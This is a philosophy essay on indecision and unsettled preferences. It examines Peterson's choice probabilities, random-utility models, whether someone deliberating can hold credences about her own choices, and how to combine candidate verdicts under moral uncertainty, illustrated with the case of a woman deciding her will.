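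Peterson proposes that not knowing what you want is not knowing what you will choose. On his view, an undecided person neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. There is no correct answer to which she values more, but there is one to which she will choose. Peterson writes x >ₚ y to mean that the person's subjective probability of choosing x over y is p. If p is close to 1 or 0, she is hardly undecided. For simplicity, he measures p with bets. If he would pay at most 10 kronor for a ticket that wins 30 kronor if he chooses Fanta, his probability of choosing Fanta is 10/30. This method requires him to have definite preferences about the bets, even though he has none about the drinks.

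Three conditions replace the usual rules for preferences:

- Reflexivity: x >₀.₅ x.
- Symmetry: if x >ₚ y, then y >₁₋ₚ x.
- Transitivity: if x >ₚ y and y >_q z, then x >ᵣ z, where r = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

The last formula means that odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 for Fanta over Coca-Cola and 3 to 1 for Coca-Cola over Pepsi, they must be 6 to 1 for Fanta over Pepsi. The formula follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which adding drinks to the menu does not change the odds of choosing Fanta over Coca-Cola. Luce proposed the axiom as a hypothesis about behaviour and tested it in experiments, but Peterson treats it as a requirement of rationality for undecided people.

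These probabilities do not yet show how good the options are. Even if he is 99 per cent likely to choose Fanta, Peterson points out, he need not regret it if he ends up with Coca-Cola. He therefore treats an undecided person as two or more people with different tastes, each with a utility function that we can measure by asking her to rank lotteries from that point of view. The value of an option is its average utility across these functions, weighted by the probabilities of choice. Suppose the probability that he will choose Fanta is 0.7, and the utilities are:

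| | Weight | Fanta | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta-preferring utilities | 0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Coca-Cola-preferring utilities | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |

Fanta is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, and Coca-Cola 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3. Peterson leaves open how far these values can guide the choice, but someone who takes the Coca-Cola has reason to be dissatisfied.

In a refinement, x >ₚ,_q y means that the probability of choosing x is at least p and at most q, with every value in between equally reasonable on the evidence. A strict preference for x is then [1, 1], and complete incomparability is [0, 1]. Indifference is [0.5, 0.5], provided that any slight improvement to x raises the probability to 1. An extra ten dollars for the hospital would lead Ana to choose it if she valued the family and the hospital exactly equally, but will hardly affect her choice if she is torn between them.

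Peterson's theory allows indecision to come in degrees without positing hidden preferences. But it equates not knowing what one will choose with not knowing what one wants, and either can occur without the other. Before the guilty weekend, Ana knows fairly well what she will choose but not what she wants. A dieter may know exactly what he wants but have no idea whether he will resist the pizza. Peterson's probabilities also concern actual choices, such as what to order while an impatient barman waits. To model idealised preferences, we would have to replace the choice at the bar with the choice after reflection, and bets on that choice are hard to settle.

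The choice axiom is also implausible as a rule for uncertainty about verdicts. Ana's probability of ranking the family above the split is 0.6, and so is her probability of ranking the split above the hospital. By Peterson's transitivity condition, her probability of ranking the family above the hospital should be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. It is actually 0.6, because a single conclusion, that kin come first, settles all three comparisons. The axiom also fails when all three options are available. Ana would then never choose the split, because it is second best on both verdicts, yet she has a 0.4 probability of choosing it over the family when those are the only two options. This pattern is not irrational, so we should give up the axiom here.

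### Slips, vagueness and imprecise beliefs

Probabilities between 0 and 1 have different meanings in several other theories of unsettled choice, and one of these is a rate of error. Someone who has firmly decided on tea may still press the coffee button on a drinks machine by mistake. Over a year, she might choose tea 97 per cent of the time, but the other 3 per cent would be slips, and she would make fewer of them if she took more care. Ana, by contrast, may well become less certain the more carefully she thinks. To treat her 0.6 as a rate of error, we would have to assume, as Luce does, that she already has a true preference and keeps misreading it.

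The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of choosing between training as a lawyer and training as a philosopher, where neither option seems at least as good as the other. John Broome has argued that such comparisons may be vague, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If so, there is no hidden answer for anyone to be 60 per cent confident in. A student could still be 60 per cent confident that she will choose law, and Peterson needs only this kind of probability.

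The difference matters for what Ana should do next. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* distinguishes cases where an agent is uncertain which outcome an act will lead to from cases where the outcome is indeterminate. A rational agent has to resolve an indeterminacy arbitrarily and is then bound by that resolution in later choices, whereas someone who is merely uncertain has a reason to go on thinking. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) represents options without a definite ranking by intervals of utility, and two options are incomparable if their intervals overlap. Ana's values for the family and for the hospital both run from 0 to 10, so the model would treat them as incomparable and could not represent her leaning towards kin.

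Finally, the uncertainty may come from imprecise beliefs about the world. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Paul Weirich calls a probability imprecise if no single number accurately characterises it, and notes that it may stay imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have such probabilities. Minardi and Savochkin (2013) derive a graded preference from imprecise beliefs. They assign a weight to each subset of a set of probability functions, and define the degree to which someone prefers f to g as the weight of the set of functions on which f has at least as much expected utility as g.

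Suppose that Ana has settled on kin and must again choose between the split and the will that depends on her son. She cannot decide whether the probability that he will be in the country is 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 or 0.9, and gives these four estimates equal weight. The will is worth more than the split only if the probability is above 0.7. Only the last estimate is that high, so her graded preference for the will is 0.25. This resembles one of Peterson's degrees of indecision, but all the uncertainty is about her son. On the deliberative reading, the 0.25 would have to be her credence that she would decide for the will.

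### What the reading can represent

Unlike the prospective reading, the deliberative reading describes Ana before she has made up her mind. If we recorded only a gap in her preferences, we could not distinguish her current state from her state next month, when she may be 95 per cent of the way to a decision. Credences in verdicts also let us follow her as she reflects. A good argument for the hospital changes the weights of the two rows but not the values in them, whereas in a model with only one utility function we would have to revise the values themselves. The reading also explains why Ana might sensibly put off signing the will. She expects to learn something by thinking, even if she already knows everything about her son and the hospital.

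The deliberative reading also seems to avoid gambles. Ana can say how close she is to putting kin first without ranking any lotteries, so her dislike of gambling with an inheritance cannot distort the answer. But only a model that uses nothing except the probabilities has this advantage. Peterson measures the probabilities with bets and the utilities with lotteries. A model without gambles would have to get the strength of Ana's preferences from the probabilities alone.

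### Probability of choice and strength of preference

Someone offered a choice between 101 dollars and 100 dollars is certain in advance that she will take the 101, though she prefers it only slightly. She would be equally certain of taking 1,000 dollars over 100, which she prefers much more strongly. If the probability of choice measured strength of preference, an extra dollar would be worth as much to her as an extra 900.

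Psychologists and economists nevertheless have a standard way to infer differences in utility from choice probabilities. In a random-utility model, the value of an option at the moment of choice is its true utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the higher total. She is more likely to pick the worse option when the true utilities are close, so researchers can estimate how close they are from how often she picks it.

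Louis Thurstone's model of 1927, in its simplest form, assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every option. If P is the probability of choosing x over y, then

P = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / σ√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 gives each option a positive weight w and sets

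P = w(x) / [w(x) + w(y)].

Luce's rule of 1959 extends this to longer menus, where the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If we write w(x) as e^(u(x)/s), the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

u(x) − u(y) = s ln[P / (1 − P)].

We get this formula from a random-utility model if the errors are independent and all follow the same extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale s. The two models give similar results in the middle of the range:

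| Probability of choosing x | Utility difference, Bradley-Terry (in units of s) | Utility difference, Thurstone (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value |

The last row is the case of the 101 dollars. It is also a practical problem. Luce's basic rule gives every option a positive probability, but Sean Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules* that real data almost always include options that nobody ever chooses. Horan examines extensions of the rule that allow probabilities of zero.

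But the objection also applies to people who are nearly certain, so allowing zeros does not answer it. Suppose our chooser misreads the notes once in a thousand times, so that P is 0.999 and the difference is 6.9 units of s. The student who is 60 per cent likely to choose law over philosophy has a difference of 0.4 units. If s were the same for both choices, one dollar would matter about seventeen times as much as the gap between the two careers. Clearly, though, s is very small for sums of money, because anyone can see which is larger, and large for careers. We can therefore infer utility differences from the probabilities only if we already know how the size of the error varies from one comparison to another, and we cannot learn that from the probabilities themselves.

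In *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* (2008), Peterson tries to deal with choices whose outcome is certain by comparing each option with a third thing. His example is a photograph of a dead cat he was fond of. Suppose he would choose 20 dollars over the photograph with probability 1/4, 30 dollars with probability 1/2 and 40 dollars with probability 3/4. If the photograph has a utility of 1, the three sums have utilities of 1/3, 1 and 3. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* objected that these utilities imply he would choose 20 dollars over 30 a quarter of the time, although he is certain to take the 30.

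Another reader tried to rescue the method by distinguishing prior from posterior probabilities. Before working out his utilities, a person would have to put the odds that he prefers 30 dollars to 20 at 3 to 1. Once he had used those odds to learn which option had the higher utility, he could become certain of his preference. This makes the figures consistent, but nobody is only 75 per cent confident of preferring 30 dollars to 20, so the prior odds do not describe anyone's real uncertainty.

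The assumption about error fails in another way for Ana. The models treat the errors for different options as independent, but the reflection that makes her value the family more also makes her value the hospital less. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a total difference of 0.81 units between the family and the hospital when applied to her probabilities of 0.6 for the family over the split and 0.6 for the split over the hospital. It gives 0.41 when applied directly to her probability of 0.6 for the family over the hospital.

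Random-utility models may still work well where a person makes many similar choices and the errors are similar in size, as when choosing soft drinks on different days. Ana's verdict is a single choice, and her credence in it depends on which arguments she expects to find convincing. Suppose her brother also gives K a credence of 0.6, but would value the family at 10 and the hospital at 9 if kin came first, with the values reversed if need came first. He is exactly as undecided as Ana, but the answer matters much less in his case.

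The sensible response is to keep the two measurements separate, as Peterson does in his soft-drink example. The credences show how likely each verdict is, and a utility function for each verdict shows how much would depend on it. To find those functions, we would have to ask Ana to rank lotteries supposing that kin come first, and then again supposing that need does. The deliberative reading can therefore describe her indecision without gambles, but measuring how strongly she would prefer one option to another requires further information, usually from lotteries.

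## Whether someone deliberating can assign probabilities to her own decision

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, both philosophers of decision theory, deny that someone deliberating can usefully have option credences, which are credences about which of her currently available options she will choose. On their view, Ana can't usefully have a credence of 0.6 in leaving everything to her family while she is deciding whether to do so. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. This seems to count against the deliberative reading, which assigns a probability to what Ana would decide.

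### The weak and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. On the strong thesis, she assigns them no probabilities at all, so only this thesis rules out the 0.6. The weak thesis is easy to accept, because if Ana were already certain that she would choose the family, she would have little left to decide.

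Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis almost as it stands but says that the weak one is false as worded. Ana is certain that she will choose exactly one of her three options, which is already a prediction about her choice with probability 1. An event with probability 0 can also still be possible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads would never settle at one half would be 0, but this is logically possible. Levi's own weak thesis is that every option must remain a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the person fully believes rules it out.

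The strong thesis allows conditional credences, such as Ana's credence that the hospital will build a new wing if it inherits everything. But it excludes more than credences about options. Suppose Ana puts the probability of the new wing at 0.9 if the hospital inherits everything and at 0.4 otherwise. If she also had an overall credence of 0.6 in the new wing, a formula that Rabinowicz gives would fix her credence in choosing the hospital:

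P(H) = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4.

So if she may not have a credence in H, she may not have one in the new wing either. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, counts this against the thesis. If the thesis were true, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could not have a credence that she will worry.

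### A bet on one's own choice

In his 1977 betting argument, Spohn measures credences with bets, as Peterson does. A ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow. If Ana is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90, her betting rate for rain, and so her credence, is 90/200, or 0.45. The size of the payout should make no difference, so her fair price for a ticket that pays $20 if it rains should be $9.

Now suppose that she is choosing between red and white wine for dinner, and that white is worth $4 more to her than red. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with two bets, here on her choosing red:

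| Price | Pays if she chooses red | Price divided by prize | Net gain | Red plus the bet, compared with white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | $1 better |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | $2 worse |

The argument has four steps:

1. If Ana has a credence in choosing red, she has a betting rate for it, which determines which bets on red she will accept.
2. If she bets on red and then chooses it, she receives the net gain as well as the wine.
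3. She will therefore take the $10 bet and order red, but refuse the $4 bet and order white.
4. The ratio of price to prize is the same in both bets, so no betting rate can explain why she takes one and refuses the other. She has no betting rate for red, and so no credence.

Rabinowicz objects to the third step because betting on red is not the same as deciding to order it. Ana might take the bet and then order white, losing $10. If q is the probability that she would follow through, the bet is worth q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10 to her, which is positive only if q is above 10/11. Spohn must therefore assume she is certain, or nearly certain, that she will do whatever is best for her. But if she is certain of that and can work out what is best, she is certain what she will order, contrary to the weak thesis.

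A more cautious version of the argument does not assume certainty. The offer of a large enough bet makes Ana more likely to order red, so her willingness to accept it cannot measure how likely she was to order red beforehand. But Rabinowicz points out that this would also rule out credences about next year's choices, since a bet placed today could influence those too. We could avoid that result by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she places it. This works for next year's choices but not for tonight's, because if she chooses the bet and the wine together, she has no time to forget.

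Rabinowicz therefore grants that nobody has betting rates for current options. He concludes that credences need not correspond to betting rates, and Hájek agrees. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it, because trying to win would keep him awake. He has a real credence without the bet, but offering him the bet would be a bad way to measure it.

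Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might work in principle. Ana agrees to a price for a bet on red without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the agreement gives her no motive to choose either wine. Suppose her credence in red is 0.6 and the prize is $10. At a price of $6, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At $5 she would lose a dollar on average if she sold, and at $7 she would lose a dollar on average if she bought. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two outcomes, she will accept it only at $6, which reveals her credence. But people almost always have some idea what the other party will ask, and other rules for choice under uncertainty give a different answer.

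Levi's own betting argument combines the bet and the choice into a single decision, so that Ana chooses among pairs such as "order white and bet on white". Since she prefers white, she loses nothing by paying $10 for a bet that pays $10 if she orders it. Her betting rate for white is then 1, and if that is her credence, she is certain that she will order white. By the weak thesis, red is no longer available to her. The same would happen in every choice, so no one could ever use principles of rational choice to reject an available option. Levi finds this unacceptable, so he gives up option credences. He adds that the argument assumes that credences are betting rates, and that he never claimed option credences were incoherent.

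Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take the bet together with the wine does not show that Ana would take the bet by itself. A motorist may be willing to swerve and accelerate but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that the pair is one of her options by hypothesis, so there can be no doubt that she would follow through. On his view, someone who considers the bet by itself is no longer deliberating about the wine.

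Hájek's reply to Levi is more relevant to the will. A person can be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. If she saw the answer at once, he says, she would have nothing to deliberate about, and the thesis would be that rationality crowds out deliberation. Levi's calculation begins with a strict preference for one option, as Ana has for white wine. But Ana has no such preference between the family and the hospital, and is reflecting to form one. The bets therefore give no reason to think that her credence that she will choose either one must be 1.

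### What option credences could be for

The other argument, which does not depend on bets, is that a person deliberating has no use for probabilities of her own options. Spohn says that she chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is. To decide on her will, Ana needs to know what each option would lead to and how much she would value the result, but not how likely she is to choose it. Levi agrees that credences are useful in deliberation only if they help to determine expected values. He allows that people could have option credences, but calls them a useless epiphenomenon in deliberation.

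Even if these probabilities are useless to someone deliberating, she may still have them. Rabinowicz points out that Ana may have had good evidence last week about what she would choose, and that starting to deliberate does not undermine it. Hájek adds that the main purpose of a credence is to record uncertainty, whether or not it helps anyone decide. He quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with utilities for events. In standard decision theory, how much someone would like it to be sunny plays no part in her choice when her acts cannot affect the weather, but we do not conclude that she has no wishes about the weather.

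Rabinowicz also suggests that option credences help people decide how to spend their time. If Ana thinks an option both unattractive and improbable, she need not give it much thought. This is sensible when she is choosing dinner from a menu, but risky when she is writing a will. She will almost certainly not choose an option she never seriously considers, so her low credence would be partly self-fulfilling.

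In other cases, a person's option credences affect how good her options look. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two towns you will be in and waits for you there. The more you incline to one town, the more likely he is to be there, and the better the other looks. Brian Skyrms models deliberation in general as repeated revision of option credences. The person starts undecided, calculates the expected utility of each option, and raises her credence in those that score above the average weighted by her current credences. She repeats this until her credence in one option is close to 1. Hájek sees this as a major theoretical use of option credences, because Skyrms can derive several kinds of equilibrium in game theory from the model. In a comment that Rabinowicz reports, Spohn answers that decision theory was never a theory of the process of deliberation, and that no adequate theory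 of that process exists.

The decision theorist James Joyce holds that deliberation requires credences about one's own acts. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) say that Joyce thinks a person becomes more confident that she will decide on an option as it comes to look better than the alternatives. When she is certain, she has decided. This seems to allow her to believe whatever she likes without evidence, but Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If Ana becomes certain that she will decide on white wine, she thereby decides on it, so her belief creates its own evidence.

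Joyce does not think these credences justify anything. In his view, it is always a mistake to conclude that you should do something because you will probably do it, or because you probably won't. He describes act probabilities as a kind of epiphenomenon, much as Levi does. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi differ mainly over words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, whereas Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence. They agree that Ana's belief that she will probably settle on the family is no reason for her to do so.

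A belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling, but this does not extend to beliefs about one's idealised preferences. If Ana becomes certain that she will sign a will in favour of her family, she will normally sign it. But becoming certain that a year of careful reflection would end in K does not make it true, so she needs evidence for that belief, as her lawyer does.

### Transparency

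Hájek finds it odd that onlookers should be able to assign probabilities to Ana's choice when she cannot. She knows everything they know about her past, and she can also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain why she might nevertheless be in a worse position to predict. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".)

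The argument starts from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather and not your own mind, whereas you would try to remember if they asked whether you believed yesterday that it would rain. Moran calls the question about your present belief transparent to the question about rain. He thinks the same holds for action, so a person who asks herself what she is going to do now normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do.

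Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house owner who asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. Your answer about today is an order, and she may charge you for the toast even if you don't eat it, whereas your answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks sarcastically whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast today. While you are making up your mind, you can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast.

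This also suggests a reply to another of Hájek's objections, that Ana's credences would have to vanish when she began deliberating and reappear when she stopped, although she had received no new evidence at either point. Any thinker who needs time to revise her beliefs will have such gaps. Liu and Price compare Ana with a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now walking round the garden thinking about a new clue. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, and she has not yet arrived at another figure.

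The comparison makes the gaps easier to understand, but it also makes the strong thesis less striking. Marple still remembers the old figure, and we could call it her credence. Liu and Price accept this, and say that much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "credence", "deliberation" and "agent". They also allow a person to have credences about her choice that result from earlier, tentative deliberation, as in Hájek's example of a choice between two job offers. If one university raises its salary offer by $10,000, the candidate may well become more likely to accept that offer before she has decided. Liu and Price exclude credences about an action that a person bases on evidence about herself while deliberating about that same action.

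So Ana may stop for the evening and say that the probability of her siding with the family is now 0.6. But while she is weighing the family's claim against the hospital's, her sister's remark that Ana always sides with the family does not help her decide between them.

Vavova makes a different criticism of Hájek in *Deliberation and prediction*. She thinks he refutes most of the arguments for the thesis but misses the problem that makes it attractive, because he concentrates on easy choices such as which wine to have. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is someone who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. Believing that she will succeed would be irrational, and she would find it hard to resolve sincerely to do something she expects not to do. If there were nothing wrong with predicting one's own actions while deliberating,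 nobody with a poor record could rationally and sincerely resolve to do anything difficult.

Vavova compares this runner with another who will certainly train but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30 per cent like the other's, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Vavova concludes that people can still predict their own decisions while deliberating, though deliberation complicates this. The figure should still influence the runner's plans, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit will look for support and avoid quitting during a stressful month. Vavova admits that she has not worked out how to represent the difference between the two runners formally. One of her suggestions is that the first runner's credence in failure could be lower than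 the known chance, which would break the usual rule that the two should match.

Her point applies more to whether Ana will finish reflecting than to where reflection would lead her. Ana may have abandoned most of the serious thinking she has planned in the past, and she should arrange her month with that in mind, but she would be wrong to treat giving up as something that merely happens to her. By contrast, she cannot simply decide that the better argument favours the family.

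### Forecasts of a later or hypothetical verdict

The strong thesis concerns options that a person is choosing among now. Levi, as quoted by Rabinowicz, says that someone facing a sequence of choices "might very well assign credal probabilities" to how he will choose at a later stage. Other people may assign probabilities to his choices at any time. Spohn once considered extending the thesis to future acts, but later allowed credences about them. Frederic Schick extends the weak thesis to future options, arguing that people can already agonise about them. Rabinowicz objects that people often need to predict their later choices. For example, a player might be able to take 9 units now or pass them up for a chance of 10 that depends partly on his own later move. He has to consider whether he will make that move.

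The thesis therefore applies to Ana when she has the will in front of her and is deciding which box to tick. It does not apply when she estimates on Monday what she will decide in a month, and still less when her lawyer estimates what she would have decided after ideal reflection. Most models of idealised preferences need estimates like these. An AI that tried to work out what a person would want if she knew more would be an observer, so even under the strong thesis it could assign probabilities to what she would decide.

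The first complication is that the thesis covers any event that depends on a current choice, as in the example of the new hospital wing. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to begin her reflection by reading her son's letters or by visiting the hospital, and thinks that K has a probability of 0.7 if she starts with the letters and 0.5 if she starts with the visit. An overall credence of 0.6 in K would imply a credence of 0.5 that she will start with the letters, which the strong thesis forbids while she is choosing. But she may keep both conditional credences. A model that specifies the reflection procedure, including where it starts, needs only the credence conditional on that procedure.

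The other complication is that a forecast can change what it predicts. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever he is told he will probably do. A machine predicts Bob with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he does not see its predictions. If the researchers show him a prediction, either it will be wrong or Bob will fail to defy it. Ana is less contrary, but she might still look harder for arguments on the other side if her lawyer told her she would certainly choose her family. A forecast of her verdict should therefore specify whether she hears the forecast while she reflects.

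### Whether one reading reduces to the other

If Ana can forecast her verdict, the deliberative reading may not seem separate from the prospective one. "My reflection would end in K" is a proposition about which she is uncertain, like "my son will be living in the country". The probability calculus allows us to let the events e₁ to eₙ in the prospective formula be the possible verdicts. Levi supports this treatment by noting that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. When Ana considers whether to sign a provisional will today, next month's verdict is part of the state of the world she has to guess.

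The objection is largely right about forecasts. A credence in a verdict obeys the same rules as a credence about the son, and Ana can revise it on the same kinds of evidence. But the verdict in a model of idealised preferences is usually hypothetical, and what Ana decides next month may differ from what she would have decided under better conditions. To count such a verdict as an event, we have to extend the prospective reading to cover what would happen as well as what will happen.

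The two kinds of proposition also enter the calculation differently. If the son moves abroad, the conditional will sends the money elsewhere, but Ana values each outcome as she did before. If her reflection ends in N instead of K, a will in favour of the family still gives the family everything, but she values that outcome differently. Writing both as events in one formula hides this difference and the assumption that the values in Ana's two rows are on a common scale.

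Another difference is Ana's control over the answer, which is easy to exaggerate. She decides what to sign, but not what an ideally informed version of herself would conclude. Still, her own reflection is an attempt to reach that conclusion, and it has an authority that a forecast lacks. Liu and Price make a similar point about tennis. While the players wait for the electronic line-calling system to rule on a ball, a spectator's phone could predict the ruling, but the prediction would not count as a ruling even if it were always correct.

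Ana also uses reasons differently from her lawyer, to reach her verdict rather than to predict it. A forecast of her verdict could not replace her weighing of reasons, because it is a prediction of what that weighing would lead her to conclude.

The objection therefore succeeds if the deliberative reading treats the 0.6 as a forecast, and so is a prospective reading extended to hypothetical events and to changes in what the person values. It fails if the 0.6 measures how strongly the reasons Ana has considered so far support kin. But then the number is less clearly a probability, since neither bets nor frequencies would measure it, and no one has shown that the degrees to which a person's reasons support an option must obey the rules of probability.

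## Combining candidate verdicts into one ranking

Ana may have to sign a will before she finishes reflecting. She then has two rankings of the same three options, one for each candidate verdict, and needs a single ranking to act on.

### Splitting the money or following the likelier verdict

Ana could simply act on the verdict in which she has the highest credence. That is K, at 0.6, so she would leave everything to her family. Or she could average each option's value over the two verdicts, weighted by her credences:

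- Family: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Hospital: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4
- Split: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7

By this rule she splits the money, although she would rank the split second under either verdict.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare the same rules for people who are unsure what morality requires. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness, and argue that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness whenever they can calculate it. Their main objection to the rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is that it depends on how we count theories. Suppose Ana notices that she might put kin first either because she owes her family something or because she loves them, and gives each version a credence of 0.3. The most likely verdict is now N, at 0.4, so under the rule everything goes to the hospital, although she is no less inclined to favour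 her family than before.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one if a person is certain that they will never require different actions from her. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The 98 versions differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories, and the rule requires Tracy to follow utilitarianism even where it conflicts with all 98.

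Choosing the option most likely to be right would be better. For Ana, that option is leaving everything to her family, which has a 0.6 probability of being right however finely she divides K. But this rule still ignores how much she could lose. She would have to leave everything to her family even if the split were worth 9.9 under both verdicts.

A more direct argument for averaging is that we usually use the same decision rule whatever we are uncertain about. Most people do not know whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7. If they give this a credence of 0.1, they should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is, even though the answer is a necessary truth and does not depend on chance. MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience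 or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out before she knew which decision rule to use. Ana may likewise not know how much of her doubt comes from ignorance of her family's debts and how much comes from her values.

### The axioms when the uncertainty is about a verdict

For lotteries, the averaging rule rests on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The usual defences of these axioms assume that the probabilities are probabilities of events, and some of these defences fail when "0.6F + 0.4H" describes an unfinished deliberation.

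People have to choose something, but this practical defence of completeness does not show that Ana's two verdicts support a complete ranking. If she ranked one option above another only when she would do so under both verdicts, she would leave the family, the split and the hospital unranked, because K and N disagree about every pair. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* discusses people whose beliefs leave more than one option permissible. Levi lets them choose among those options by a secondary concern for security. On the common scale this favours the split, which is worth at least 7 to Ana, while each of the others might be worth 0. The paper describes a rule of this kind as very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than giving up completeness alone does.

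Continuity seems reasonable for lotteries because people accept tiny risks of disaster for small benefits, as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. We can also vary a stated chance until someone is indifferent. Nobody can vary Ana's credence in K like that, since only reasons should change it. She can imagine being 70 per cent sure of K, which would make the family and the split tie at 7, but she has to assume that whatever made her surer didn't change the values in either row. Continuity may also fail within a verdict. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's ethics, in which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but no gamble between murder and failing to help is exactly as bad as lying. If Ana's K were absolute in this way, no finite numbers would represent it. With infinite ones, even a credence of 0.01 in K would determine what she should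 put in her will.

The defence of independence, that a lottery yields at most one of its prizes, applies here only in part. At most one of K and N will be Ana's verdict, so an option's value under N should not affect its value under K. But the axiom concerns mixtures of options, and uncertainty about the verdict does not turn an option into a mixture. If Ana signs a will in favour of her family, they inherit whether her verdict is K or N.

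The difference is clearest for a further assumption, the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery has other lotteries as prizes, and the assumption is that only the overall chance of each final outcome matters. Compare three wills:

| Will | Probability that the family inherits | Value under K | Value under N | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the family | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
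| Draw from an urn, six balls in ten for the family | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Whichever heir Ana puts first after reflection | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ana clearly should not be indifferent between the urn and the last will, because the will sends the money wherever she would then want it to go, while the urn may well send it to the other heir. Reduction implies that she should be indifferent, since the family has the same probability of inheriting under both. It is therefore a mistake to write both as 0.6F + 0.4H and calculate a single value.

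We can restore reduction by including the verdict in the outcome, so that "the family inherits and kin come first" differs from "the family inherits and need comes first". The axioms then require Ana to rank outcomes with different verdicts. For example, she must compare the family inheriting if kin come first with the hospital inheriting if need comes first. Both have a value of 10 in the table, but only because we assumed a common scale.

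### Rankings that run in a circle

People usually defend transitivity by pointing out that someone with circular preferences will pay for a series of exchanges that leaves her where she started. This defence still holds for verdicts, and it counts against ranking options by the probability that Ana would prefer them.

With two verdicts of unequal credence, such a ranking merely copies the likelier one. With three it may not be a ranking at all. Suppose that Ana is choosing among three charities, A, B and C, and thinks it equally likely that reflection would lead her to each of these orders, from best to worst:

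- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A is above B in two of the three orders, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two. Each of these preferences therefore has a probability of 2/3, although every possible verdict is transitive. If Ana pays a small fee whenever an exchange would probably be an improvement, she can go from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C. She then has what she started with but has paid three fees, which is a loss under every verdict. Peterson's transitivity condition rules out the cycle, because it requires A over C to have a probability of 4/5, but the probability is 1/3. Ana's mistake is treating "probably better" as "better", not thinking the three orders equally likely.

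Unequal credences can produce a cycle too. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager with three applicants for a job. A is a single mother with no other offers, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background. Jason has a credence of 0.3 in a view that ranks them ABC, 0.3 in one that gives BCA, and 0.4 in one that gives CAB. A then beats B with a probability of 0.7, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. The three orders are rotations of each other, so it seems natural to follow the most likely one and hire C.

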